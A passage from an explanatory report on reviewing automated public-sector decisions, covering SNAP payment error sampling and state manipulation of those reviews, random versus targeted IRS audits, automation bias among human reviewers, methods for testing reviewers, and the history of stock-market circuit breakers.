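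The IRS seized far less property in the years after the act, but the ban's effect is hard to isolate because the same act gave taxpayers new rights to a hearing and made some kinds of staff misconduct grounds for dismissal. A similar law in Australia might have stopped DHS from judging its managers by the number of reviews, but the savings would have remained in the budget and the software would have sent notices at the same rate.

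Australia's remedies focus on the budget process. The Royal Commission recommended that proposals include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation, and that departments document the assumptions behind savings from compliance schemes. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had implemented both recommendations. These changes should make a bad forecast easier to spot, but they do not require anyone to lower it when actual savings fall short.

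A stronger rule would let a government book a saving only after people had re-examined a random sample of completed decisions. Suppose an agency plans 100,000 reviews and expects each to save £1,000, or £100 million in total. After it completes a small batch, independent reviewers re-examine 400 randomly chosen decisions and uphold 60%, with an average saving of £700. The government would then book 100,000 × 0.60 × £700 = £42 million, less the cost of the reviews. A cautious finance ministry could instead use 55%, roughly the lower end of the margin of error, and book £38.5 million before that cost.

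Under this rule, Robodebt's pilots would have supported much smaller savings. If DHS had counted only the 40% of recipients who made contact, and all of them had owed the average amount expected, the original A$1.1 billion in savings would have fallen to A$440 million. Reviewers would have had to check the sampled debts against payslips, because if they had followed the department's own rules, they would have upheld averaging. The Ombudsman did much the same when he concluded that those rules matched the legislation.

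Under this rule, the finance ministry must pay for the trial before it can count any saving, and genuine overpayments continue in the meantime. The agency must also repeat the sample whenever it changes the process, because results from the old process may not predict results from the new one, just as HMRC's pilot was a poor guide to its wider campaign.

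## Standing random samples: the SNAP payment error reviews

A standing sample is a random sample of decisions that an agency draws continuously and has people re-examine to estimate its error rate. This also lets the agency see whether the rate changes after it adopts a new rule or data source. A finance ministry that re-examines one batch of decisions before it records a saving learns only about that batch.

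In a random sample, every decision has a known chance of selection, so the share of errors in the sample is an estimate of the share in the whole caseload. Other checks can't produce an error rate, because nobody knows how the decisions they examine compare with the rest. An investigation starts from a suspicion about a particular person. An appeal starts from someone who objects, and many people with a good case never appeal, as happened under Robodebt. A supervisor who inspects one file finds out only whether that file is right.

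The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food benefit programme formerly called food stamps, has run such a sample since the 1970s. It reached more than 37 million people in March 2026 (Lieb 2026, *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon*). State agencies decide who qualifies and how much each household receives, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) supervises them. The federal government has always paid for the benefits themselves.

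### How the reviews work

Each month, every state draws one random sample of households that are receiving benefits ("active cases") and another of decisions to deny, suspend or end benefits ("negative cases"). Only the active cases count towards the payment error rate. The federal rules on their number are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 275.11 Sampling*. A state with 60,000 or more households must review at least 2,400 a year, and one with fewer than 10,000 must review at least 300. Between those sizes:

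annual sample = 300 + 0.042 × (households − 10,000)

A state with 30,000 households therefore reviews 1,140. States can choose a smaller sample, with a minimum of 1,020 for the largest caseloads, if they agree not to challenge the resulting error rate because of the sample's size. The minimum stops rising at 60,000 households because a sample's precision depends mainly on how many households it includes.

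The state usually starts at a random point in a list of cases and selects cases at a fixed interval from there. Florida had about 1.26 million households on SNAP in July 2026, according to WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026). If it used the smaller minimum, it would review 85 households a month, or about one in 15,000. The state may not replace a selected household with an easier one. The sample leaves out some cases, including households under investigation for deliberate violations and those still receiving benefits while they appeal an adverse action.

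*Provisions To Improve the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program's Quality Control System* (2023), a USDA proposal to reform the reviews, describes the next steps. A state reviewer examines one month of the household's benefits. The reviewer interviews the household, normally face to face, checks its circumstances with sources such as employers and banks, and works out what it should have received. If that differs from what the state paid by more than a set tolerance, the reviewer also checks the month in which the agency last approved the benefits. The smaller of the two differences counts as the error. Using the smaller difference lowers the measured error rate, and in 2015 USDA's inspector general recommended ending the practice.

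The tolerance was $57 a month in fiscal 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025. If a household should have received $300, an overpayment of $50 counts as zero, but an overpayment of $60 counts in full. According to USDA, the tolerance was $5 until 1999 and $50 in 2012 and 2013. Raising it lowers the error rate even if no decisions improve, so rates from years far apart are not strictly comparable.

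Together, the states review about 50,000 active cases a year, and federal reviewers at USDA then re-review about half of them, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*. The re-review includes every case that a state failed to complete or declared exempt from review, which makes it harder for states to drop awkward cases. A state that disagrees with a federal finding can take it to an arbitrator.

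### Correcting the state's figure

Federal findings carry more weight than the state's, but they cover fewer cases. USDA combines the two with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how one quantity changes with another. The formula is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 275.23 Determination of State agency program performance*:

corrected average error = federal average in the subsample + b × (state average in the full sample − state average in the subsample)

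The number b is the average rise in the federal finding for each extra dollar of error that the state found.

In an invented state, reviewers examine 1,000 households and find an average overpayment of $20 a month. Federal reviewers re-examine 400 of them. In those 400, the state had found an average overpayment of $18, but the federal reviewers find $24. If b is 0.9, the corrected average is:

24 + 0.9 × (20 − 18) = $25.80

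The formula raises the federal figure slightly because, by the state's own findings, the 400 households had smaller errors than the full sample. If the average benefit is $300, the overpayment rate is $25.80 ÷ $300 = 8.6%. The state's uncorrected rate would have been 6.7%. USDA repeats the calculation for underpayments and adds the two rates. With corrected underpayments of 1.2%, the state's payment error rate is 9.8%.

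Another formula deals with missing reviews. If a state completes less than 98% of its required sample, USDA adds:

2 × (1 − share completed) × standard error

The standard error measures how far the estimate typically strays by chance. For a state that completed 90% of its reviews and has a standard error of one percentage point, the addition for missing cases is only 0.2 points. If the completed cases had an error rate of 8% and the missing ones would have had 40%, the true rate would be 11.2%, but the formula would give 8.2%. In 2023, USDA proposed that cases a state cannot validate should count as complete errors. That would give 17.2% in the same example, which is too high, though it would give the state a strong reason to finish its reviews.

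The national rate is an average of the state rates, weighted by each state's share of total benefits, so California affects it far more than South Dakota does.

Reviewers judge each case against federal eligibility rules and the household's actual circumstances. If a state's software misapplied a federal rule, reviewers would count the resulting decisions as errors. The reviews offer less protection when the federal instructions are wrong.

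### The 2025 result

USDA (2026) announced on 24 June 2026 that the national payment error rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, down from 10.93% the year before (USDA, 2025). The department put the fiscal 2025 errors at $10.1 billion and described the rate as evidence of significant waste.

That description fits only part of the sum. The rate adds overpayments of 9.28% to underpayments of 1.33%, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*. The centre is a left-leaning think tank that campaigns against cuts to SNAP, but these figures come from USDA. Dividing the sum in the same proportion gives about $8.8 billion in overpayments and $1.3 billion in underpayments. The rate also doesn't measure fraud. USDA attributes the errors largely to unintentional mistakes, such as a miscalculated expense or a household that forgot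 to report a change in income.

South Dakota had the lowest state rate, at 2.47%, and Alaska the highest, at 23.15%. Nine states were below 6%, the level at which USDA requires a correction plan. Some of the spread reflects policy as well as competence. Alaska's rate had been 60% in 2023, according to NewsNation's *SNAP error rates*, and its health department attributed its high rates to its decision to continue food assistance even when some documents were missing. Some of those payments will have gone to people who qualified. A stricter state would have made fewer payment errors but left more eligible people without food benefits.

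### Denials, suspensions and terminations

States check adverse actions by reviewing a monthly sample of negative cases. A state that takes at least 5,000 such actions a month reviews at least 800 a year, or 680 if it gives up the right to challenge the sample's size. It draws the sample from a list of actions, so a household that it refuses twice in a month appears twice.

Reviewers check whether each denial, suspension or termination was valid, whether the state acted on time, and whether it explained the decision accurately to the household. The result is the case and procedural error rate, the percentage of reviewed actions that were invalid. The rate doesn't account for the dollars involved, so a technically defective letter counts the same as a family's wrongful loss of all its benefits.

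USDA publishes the case and procedural error rate separately from the payment error rate. The payment error rate rises when a state pays a family $100 too much, but does not change when the state wrongly refuses the family altogether.

Some households that lose benefits appear in neither sample. The active sample covers only households receiving benefits, and the negative sample leaves out cases that closed because the approval period ran out. Households usually have to renew every six or twelve months, and some that still qualify lose their benefits because they miss an interview or a form arrives late. In Louisiana, 75% of the people who lost SNAP between July 2025 and June 2026 did so for procedural reasons, according to KFF Health News' *Food Aid Enrollment Tanks After SNAP Rule Changes*. Many of them may no longer have qualified, but neither error rate includes all of those who still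 did.

### How states biased their reviews

States carried out the initial reviews themselves. They used to earn federal bonuses for good performance on the reviews and could face penalties for high error rates. USDA examined all 53 state agencies, including those of the District of Columbia and two territories, between April 2015 and September 2016. It could validate the review systems of only 11, and it published no national payment error rate for fiscal 2015 or 2016.

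More than half of the agencies had used committees to discuss and soften errors before submitting cases to USDA. More than half had misapplied eligibility policy, sometimes deliberately. For example, some reviewers averaged a household's earnings over a period chosen to bring the result closer to what the state had already paid. Other agencies withheld information or coded difficult cases as incomplete. Managers also pressured reviewers to agree with the original decision.

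The regression could not fix this. Federal reviewers relied heavily on the files that states sent them, so both reviews could miss an error that a state had left out of the file. The formula corrects for disagreement between state and federal reviewers who see the same evidence, so it cannot account for an error that neither records.

Between 2017 and 2021 the Department of Justice settled with eight states over allegations that they had biased their reviews. It brought the cases under the False Claims Act, the federal law against obtaining government money by deception. It also settled with a contractor that had advised all eight. Congress abolished the bonuses in 2018. USDA later said it had regained confidence in the states' data, and it also proposed that reviewers no longer report to the managers responsible for the original decisions.

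### The new cost share

The sums at stake are now far larger. Under a law that President Trump signed in July 2025, most states will have to pay a share of benefit costs starting in October 2027, the start of fiscal 2028, and that share will depend on their payment error rate. The table combines the cost-share brackets with the 2025 results, from Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026) and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities.

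| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | States in this range in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | 9 |
| 6% to under 8% | 5% | 6 |
| 8% to under 10% | 10% | 16 |
| 10% to under 13.33% | 15% | 13 |
| 13.33% or more | 15% after a delay | 6, and the District of Columbia |

States can choose either their 2025 or 2026 rate for the first year. From fiscal 2029, the rate from three years earlier applies, according to Federal Funds Information for States (2025).

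The older penalty, which still exists, makes allowance for chance. USDA can impose it only if there is a 95% probability that a state's rate was more than 5% above the national rate for at least two years running. The penalty is:

benefits × (error rate − 6%) × 10%

A state that issues $1.5 billion in benefits and has an error rate of 12% would owe $225 million under the new brackets, compared with $9 million without them. The brackets also make no allowance for sampling error. If the state's true rate were exactly 8%, its estimated rate would fall below 8% in about half of all years, and it would owe $75 million in those years and $150 million in the others. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, found that states' shares would vary considerably from year to year by chance alone.

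The delay for the worst performers also means that a state can owe more at first if it lowers its error rate. A state with a 2025 rate of 13.33% or more pays nothing until fiscal 2029, and one with a 2026 rate that high pays nothing until fiscal 2030. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in a year, the largest fall of any state. It therefore lost the delay and may owe about $100 million, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. Florida's 2025 rate was 12.97%, which would cost it about $900 million in the first year. The state's unofficial figures for 2026 were above 14% in the autumn, and if USDA confirms a rate that high, Florida will owe nothing for two years.

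Opponents and supporters of the cost share both criticise this exemption. *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, cites reporting from New Mexico and a whistleblower's allegation in Maryland as signs that the exemption could tempt officials to keep their error rates high. Cato wants Congress to abolish the exemption and keep the deadline. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities wants Congress to give every state a delay and eventually repeal the cost share.

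### Fewer errors or fewer applicants

Cato defends the deadline by arguing that the financial incentive is working. Thirty-eight states and the District of Columbia reported lower provisional error rates for 2026 than for 2025. Indiana's reported rate fell from 9.77% to 6.06% after it funded 65 posts for a team that checks extra cases before authorising benefits. Such checks make the payments themselves more accurate, whereas the old committees changed the findings on cases already in the sample. However, the provisional rates come from the states, and USDA has not yet corrected them.

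A state can also lower its rate by paying fewer of the households whose benefits are hard to calculate. Take an invented state with 100,000 households that all receive the same benefit. Of these, 20,000 have irregular earnings and an error rate of 30%, and the other 80,000 have an error rate of 5%. The overall rate is 10%, so the state pays 15% of the cost. If new paperwork drives out half of the households with irregular earnings, the rate becomes:

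(10,000 × 30% + 80,000 × 5%) ÷ 90,000 = 7.8%

The state's share falls to 5%, even though the state has not become any better at calculating benefits. The 10,000 families who left may all have been eligible.

Arizona may be an example. Its reported rate fell from 10.80% to 6.48%, and Cato credits $10.8 million of extra funding, a call centre and continuous checks against wage records. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities points out that the number of Arizonans on SNAP fell by more than half in the ten months after the law passed. The state had laid off hundreds of staff and then demanded much more documentation, including proof of who lived in a household even when there was no reason to doubt it. Both accounts could be true. The law also widened work requirements and removed some immigrants' eligibility, so part of the fall in enrolment was intended. The payment error rate can't show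 how much each cause contributed, because its sample no longer includes the people who lost their benefits. The sample of negative cases provides some evidence, but it doesn't affect states' share of the costs.

### Why the results come late

USDA and the states must finish their reviews and disputes by 31 May, and USDA must announce the rates by 30 June. The fiscal 2025 rates therefore came almost nine months after the year ended on 30 September 2025. By then the October 2024 sample was about 20 months old, and the state may have approved those households' benefits up to a year before that October. A measure on this timetable could not have stopped HMRC's Child Benefit campaign, which opened 24,000 enquiries in about three months.

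Provisional figures arrive sooner, but still months late. Florida's reports to its legislature in September, October and November 2026 included data only up to March, April and May. Agri-Pulse reported that in Ohio, where counties run the programme, an official complained at a roundtable that error figures arrive three months late, which prevents quick corrections.

Such delays also make it easy to misjudge a remedy. Florida's legislature set aside $4 million in 2026 for a contractor to look for errors with machine learning, and the state signed the contract on 11 September. WLRN reported that the effort appeared to have had the opposite effect, because the average error rate had risen from 14.49% in the September report to 14.61% in November's. But the November figure covers cases only up to May, so the contractor cannot have caused the increase. The figures cannot show whether its work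 helped until well into 2027.

Confirmation is the slowest part because federal re-review and arbitration take months, and states would hardly accept a bill for hundreds of millions of dollars without them. But a state can act on its own reviewers' findings before the official rate is ready. If five of the 85 households sampled in a month have the same miscalculated deduction, the reviewers can report it that week. The state must correct the sampled cases anyway, by repaying underpayments and recovering overpayments, but finding everyone else affected by the same fault takes a further search. A fault that affected only 1% of households would appear, on average, in fewer than one of the 85 cases a month.

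Sampled reviews also depend on reviewers knowing the right answer. The 2025 law expanded the work requirement immediately, but USDA did not issue detailed guidance on it until 11 June 2026. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, that guidance confirmed that some states had applied the requirement to older adults who should have been exempt. For eleven months, reviewers in those states could have made the same mistake as the staff whose decisions they were checking.

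### Unemployment insurance and British benefits

The US unemployment insurance system has a similar standing sample, the Department of Labor's Benefit Accuracy Measurement programme. States select paid claims at random every week, and investigators contact claimants and employers to establish what each payment should have been. States also sample denied claims, as they do in SNAP. The financial incentive is different because states normally pay unemployment benefits from taxes on their own employers, so an overpayment costs the state's fund money whatever the sample finds.

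In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions also uses random samples of claims to publish annual estimates of fraud and error in the benefit system, though it does not review every benefit every year. It reports overpayments and underpayments separately and divides them into fraud, claimants' mistakes and officials' mistakes, which makes the results harder to misread as a single figure for waste. However, the samples include only claims in payment, so the underpayment estimates leave out people who were wrongly refused.

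## Random or risk-targeted selection of cases for human review

No agency has enough staff to re-examine every decision its software makes, so it has to choose which cases to review. Random selection picks cases by chance, as in the SNAP samples. Risk-targeted selection uses a rule or model to score every case and sends reviewers the ones most likely to be wrong or fraudulent. Targeting finds more errors with the same staff, but random selection provides an error rate and can reveal faults that nobody suspected.

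Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a month and can review 200 of them. In 1,000 cases the claimant has irregular earnings, and 20% of those decisions are wrong. Among the other 9,000, 2% are wrong. The agency makes 380 wrong decisions a month, an error rate of 3.8%. A random sample of 200 cases would contain about eight wrong decisions, while 200 cases with irregular earnings would contain about 40. Targeting irregular earnings would correct about five times as many errors, but reviewers would never see the other 9,000 cases, which contain nearly half of the wrong decisions.

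### How many random cases are enough

If a share *e* of decisions is wrong, the chance that *n* random cases contain at least one wrong decision is:

chance = 1 − (1 − e)^n

The term in brackets is the chance that one case is right, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that they all are. At a 1% error rate, a sample of 300 cases has a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of including at least one error. As with the SNAP samples, the size of the whole caseload hardly matters.

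| Share of decisions wrong | Random cases for a 95% chance of at least one wrong decision |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Reviewers therefore need to check only a few cases to find a large fault. The invented agency took six weeks to notice that 30% of its suspensions were wrong, but checking nine suspensions in the first week would have given it a 95% chance of finding a wrong one. Small faults take many more checks to find. A single wrong decision may also be an ordinary slip, so reviewers have to record the cause of each error before anyone can tell that several errors have the same cause.

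Estimating the rate of wrong decisions takes more cases than finding one example. If reviewers find 15 wrong decisions in 300 cases, the estimated rate is 5%, with a margin of about 2.5 percentage points either way. Halving that margin takes four times as many cases. If reviewers find no wrong decisions, the true rate is probably below 3 divided by the number of cases reviewed, which is 1% for 300 cases.

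The EDPS points out that sampling happens after the decisions have taken effect and leaves errors in the unsampled cases uncorrected. With 20,000 decisions and a 1% error rate, a sample of 300 would on average catch three of the 200 wrong ones.

The EDPS also warns that a sample can miss poor performance in a particular group. About 800 of the 23,794 people in HMRC's Child Benefit campaign were in Northern Ireland, where travel through Dublin made residents look like emigrants. A random sample of 100 cases would have included three or four of them. Even if all four had been eligible, HMRC could have put that down to luck, because at the campaign's overall eligibility rate of 59% it would happen about one time in eight. HMRC would have needed nearly 2,900 random cases to get 100 from Northern Ireland, but it could have drawn 100 from that group separately, enough to estimate a 90% eligibility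 rate to within about six points.

When a group is sampled separately, its result has to be weighted by the group's share of the total. Northern Ireland's share is 3.5%, so if 90% of its sample and 58% of a sample from everywhere else were eligible, the overall rate would be 0.035 × 90% + 0.965 × 58%, or 59%. A simple average of the two would give 74%.

### Learning only from the cases selected

Targeting gets worse when the agency trains its model on the results of its own reviews. In the example, reviewers check only people with irregular earnings, so the model is trained only on those cases. If a faulty pension record makes 10% of the other decisions wrong, no reviewer sees those errors, and nothing in the training data can raise those cases' scores. Reviewers still find errors in a fifth of the cases they open, so the targeting appears to work. Researchers call this the selective labels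 problem, because the agency knows the right answer only for the cases somebody checked.

One solution is to give every case some chance of selection and to record what that chance was. The agency could review 150 of the 1,000 cases with irregular earnings and 50 of the other 9,000. It would expect to find 30 errors in one group and one in the other. To estimate the total, it divides each error by that case's chance of selection:

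30 ÷ (150 ÷ 1,000) + 1 ÷ (50 ÷ 9,000) = 200 + 180 = 380 wrong decisions

This gives the true figure and still finds 31 errors, compared with eight from a purely random 200. Statisticians call it the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Its weakness is that each error found in the lightly sampled group counts as 180. If reviewers found two errors there instead of one, the estimated rate would rise from 3.8% to 5.6%, and in about a third of months they would find none and report 2%.

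### Random and targeted tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses both random and risk-targeted selection for its tax audits. These audits check taxpayers' returns rather than the agency's own decisions, but the statistical problem is the same. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg et al., 2022) describes the IRS system and tests ways of combining the two kinds of selection.

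Under its National Research Program, the IRS audits a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, almost line by line. It draws separate samples by income and by the tax credits claimed, then weights them to represent all taxpayers. It uses the results to estimate how much tax people underreport and to train a model that scores other returns for targeted audits, which are narrower and make up about 98% of all audits. The IRS does not train the model on the results of targeted audits, so the model's earlier selections do not skew its training data. The drawback of random audits is that many of the people audited have done nothing wrong, and the IRS has been under pressure to do fewer of them.

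Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, simulated alternative ways of choosing returns to audit. They used random audits from 2006 to 2014, for which they knew every outcome. Each year a program could choose 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000, based on underreported tax predicted from about 500 items on each return. It received the results a year later. All the methods began with two years of random selection, and the researchers repeated the simulation 20 times on different subsets of the data.

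Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, groups returns into bands by predicted risk. It usually picks from the riskier bands but chooses at random within each band, so every return has a known chance of selection. The table compares two settings of this method with simpler ones.

| Method | Tax found | Bias of the population estimate | Spread of the estimate (standard deviation) | Audits finding under $200 |
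|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest, with some random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, higher yield | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, lower spread | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Pure targeting found over three times as much tax as random selection, and its yield held up over the years despite the feedback problem. The researchers suggest that the model's mistakes and year-to-year changes in the returns made it explore by accident, but they caution that this might not be enough in a larger population. The simulated program audited about one return in 18, whereas the IRS audits about one in 190, so a real model could stay much closer to the kinds of returns it has already learned from.

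The harm was to the population estimate, which was off by 16% on average. Making a tenth of the audits random cut that to 6%. Henderson and colleagues still reject the mixed method for public use because it offers no guarantee against bias, and they prefer their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling. That preference is debatable, because the mixed method's estimate for a single year was typically off by about 10%, counting both bias and spread, compared with about 25% for the better setting of Adaptive Bin Sampling. The case for the unbiased method is that its errors cancel out over time, while a bias persists and nobody can measure it without a random sample.

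### Choosing what to target

Random audits also show which people a targeting rule burdens unnecessarily. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) used them to estimate how often people at each income level understate their tax. It found that misreporting rose steadily with income, yet in the most recent years the IRS had audited the lowest earners at the same rate as the highest.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used about 148 million tax returns for 2014, the 780,627 targeted audits of those returns, and 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They calculated the racial gap in audit rates in two ways, assuming that one would understate it and the other overstate it. Voter records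 from North Carolina, which include race, supported this assumption.

Black taxpayers faced audits at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the gap was among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supplements low earnings. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to face an audit as other claimants. Software makes most of these audit selections and does not use race.

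To find out why, the researchers used the random audits to simulate other selection rules, keeping the share of EITC claimants audited at 1.45%. They could not have done this with targeted audits alone, because the IRS does not know what it would have found in the returns it did not audit.

| Selection rule for EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
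| Highest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest predicted underreporting of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Highest true underreporting of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The gap depended on what the model was built to predict. Overclaimed credits often involve a child who does not meet the rules for living with the taxpayer, and these errors were more common on Black claimants' returns. The largest amounts of underreported tax came from business owners who hid so much income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and these owners were disproportionately not Black. The IRS keeps its selection methods confidential, but it says its main EITC audit programme aims to detect ineligible claims. Selecting returns by predicted overclaims also closely reproduced the actual audit pattern.

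Audits selected under the broader target would find more on average, $10,164 compared with $5,952. They would also cost much more, because an EITC audit involving substantial business income costs the IRS about $370 and other EITC audits about $23. On these figures, audits under the narrow target find roughly $180 per dollar of audit cost and those under the broad one about $30, so an agency with a fixed budget has a reason to prefer the narrow target. That calculation omits the burden on taxpayers. The IRS withholds the refund during about two-thirds of EITC audits and generally disallows the claim if the claimant does not answer its letter. Selection for review can therefore lead to an adverse action even when the claim was correct.

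An agency can test a targeting rule on a random sample before using it on anyone. The Better Government Lab's *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026) does this with SNAP review data from 2017 to 2023. Its preliminary analysis suggests that self-employed households have many small errors but fewer errors above the tolerance than households with ordinary jobs, so a state that singled them out might burden the wrong people. However, the public data omit households that reviewers found wholly ineligible, so the data cannot be used to train a model to recognize those cases.

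### Whether the reviewer is right

These calculations hold only if reviewers can recognise a wrong decision. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people are bad at this. Of the 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents he surveyed, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress officials' discretion to depart from an algorithm, and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement. He found little evidence that any of these approaches catches errors.

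Much of the research he cites concerns automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. People who overrule algorithms often choose the wrong cases, and judges in several parts of the United States have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial. Explanations can increase people's trust in bad advice, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. But staff who screened child welfare calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

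Green thinks the difficulty is built into the task, because an agency adopts an algorithm for predicting better than its staff and then asks the same staff to judge the predictions. He concludes that oversight rules create false confidence and shift the blame for failures onto front-line workers. He proposes instead that agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human checks work, and win public approval before using it.

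His criticism applies to people who judge an algorithm's output as it appears. Someone who re-examines a sample later has more time and often an easier question. Nobody can check today whether a defendant will reoffend, but a reviewer can use a payslip to check whether a claimant earned too much in March. The advantage disappears if the reviewer never asks for the payslip and only rereads a file that already shows the software's conclusion.

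Reviewers may still make mistakes when they have good evidence. In a 2023 experiment described by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience. In a 2025 study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some received no recommendations, and the rest received them from either a system designed to reduce bias or one that was not. Participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer inside a benefits agency may do the same, as the SNAP committees that softened their findings did.

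Agreement rates don't show whether reviewers are thinking for themselves. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate could come from careful officers using a good system or from officers who approve nearly everything without checking.

### Testing the reviewers

In a blind re-decision, the reviewer decides the case from the evidence without seeing the software's answer. Green considers it promising to have people decide before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Blind re-decision takes longer than checking a finished decision, and it fails if the evidence is wrong. For example, a blind reviewer given HMRC's travel records would also have concluded that a family had left the country.

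When the software and the reviewer disagree, a third person needs to decide which is right. Suppose a decision is yes or no, the software is wrong 3% of the time and the reviewer 5%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 7.7% of cases, and the software will be wrong in only 37% of those. If the agency counted every disagreement as a software error, it would report more than twice the true error rate.

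Planted test cases measure how much reviewers miss. Airport security uses a version of this called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images and tells the screener at once whether they spotted them. An agency could slip decisions with known errors into the reviewers' pile. If they catch 35 of 50, their detection rate is 70%, and the agency can correct the sample's result:

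true error rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate is the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly mark as errors, which the agency can measure by planting correct decisions along with the known errors. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, raise no false alarms and report errors in 3.5% of cases, the true error rate is about 5%. A review of 300 cases has a 95% chance of revealing a fault that affects 1% of decisions if reviewers catch every error. That chance falls to 88% if they catch 70%, and returning it to 95% takes about 430 cases. These corrections hold only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, and the agency can't plant kinds of error it hasn't thought of.

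Some agencies use two reviewers. The second can check the first one's conclusion, or both can work without seeing each other's answers, which reduces the first one's influence. If each independently misses 30% of wrong decisions, both will miss only 9%. But if 20% of wrong decisions look correct to anyone who relies on the file, both reviewers will miss those. If each also independently misses another 10% through inattention, together they will still miss about 21%. For errors that the file doesn't reveal, one reviewer who telephones the employer is more useful than a second who only reads the file.

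### Does review improve decisions?

Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, recommend a "human alongside the loop", in which staff regularly check a random sample of an AI system's outputs. They say this also keeps staff in practice at doing the work themselves. They recommend more scrutiny for more autonomous systems, so a tool that finds documents would need less checking than one that refuses claims.

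Random selection also lets an agency test the review itself. Reviewed and unreviewed cases should otherwise be alike, so a later difference in successful appeals is an effect of the review. Ho, one of the same group, had used this method with other colleagues in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019), a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals from 2003 to 2016. The board's staff lawyers reviewed randomly chosen draft decisions and could notify judges of any legal error before the decision went out. The study found no appreciable reduction in appeals or reversals. Its explanation was that the board also used the reviews to report its own accuracy, and aiming for a high accuracy score conflicted with finding and correcting errors. USDA's proposal would address part of the same conflict by stopping SNAP reviewers from reporting to the managers whose decisions they check.

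## Circuit breakers in stock markets and software

A review can show an agency that its decisions are going wrong, but the decisions continue until someone acts on the finding. A circuit breaker stops them automatically. It is named after the switch in a household fuse box that cuts the power when a wire carries too much current. That switch has the three parts of every circuit breaker: a signal (the current), a limit (the number of amps the wire can safely carry) and a rule for restarting (a person turns the switch back on).

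A kill switch also stops a whole process, but only after someone notices the trouble, decides that it justifies a halt and pulls the switch. Knight Capital's staff noticed almost at once that their unwanted positions were growing, but still took 45 minutes to stop them. A volume cap doesn't depend on anyone noticing trouble, but it is always on, so it delays correct decisions in ordinary weeks. A circuit breaker has no effect until its signal passes the limit, so it interferes very little while all is well, but it does nothing about a fault that the signal misses.

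### How US exchanges came to halt trading

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. A presidential commission under Nicholas Brady observed that breakdowns in trading during the crash had amounted to a series of unplanned halts. The commission preferred halts that the exchanges designed and coordinated in advance to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The quotation and the history below come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The group consisted of the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, with advisers from large trading firms, so it was evaluating its own mechanism.

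The exchanges have changed the limits several times since.

| Year of rule | Size of fall that halts trading | What happened under it |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow (then 12% and 19%) | No halt |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points (then 5.4% and 8.5%) | Two halts on 27 October 1997 |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% of the Dow | No halt, even on 6 May 2010 |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies | Four halts in March 2020 |

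The early limits were fixed numbers of points, so they became tighter as share prices rose. On 27 October 1997 a fall of 350 points, by then only 4.5%, stopped trading for half an hour. Prices kept falling after the market reopened, and 24 minutes later the second limit closed it for the day. SEC staff found that the Dow had already fallen that far on 11 other days since 1945, and they saw little sign that buyers had disappeared. The two limits were also so close together that sellers may have hurried to sell before the second one.

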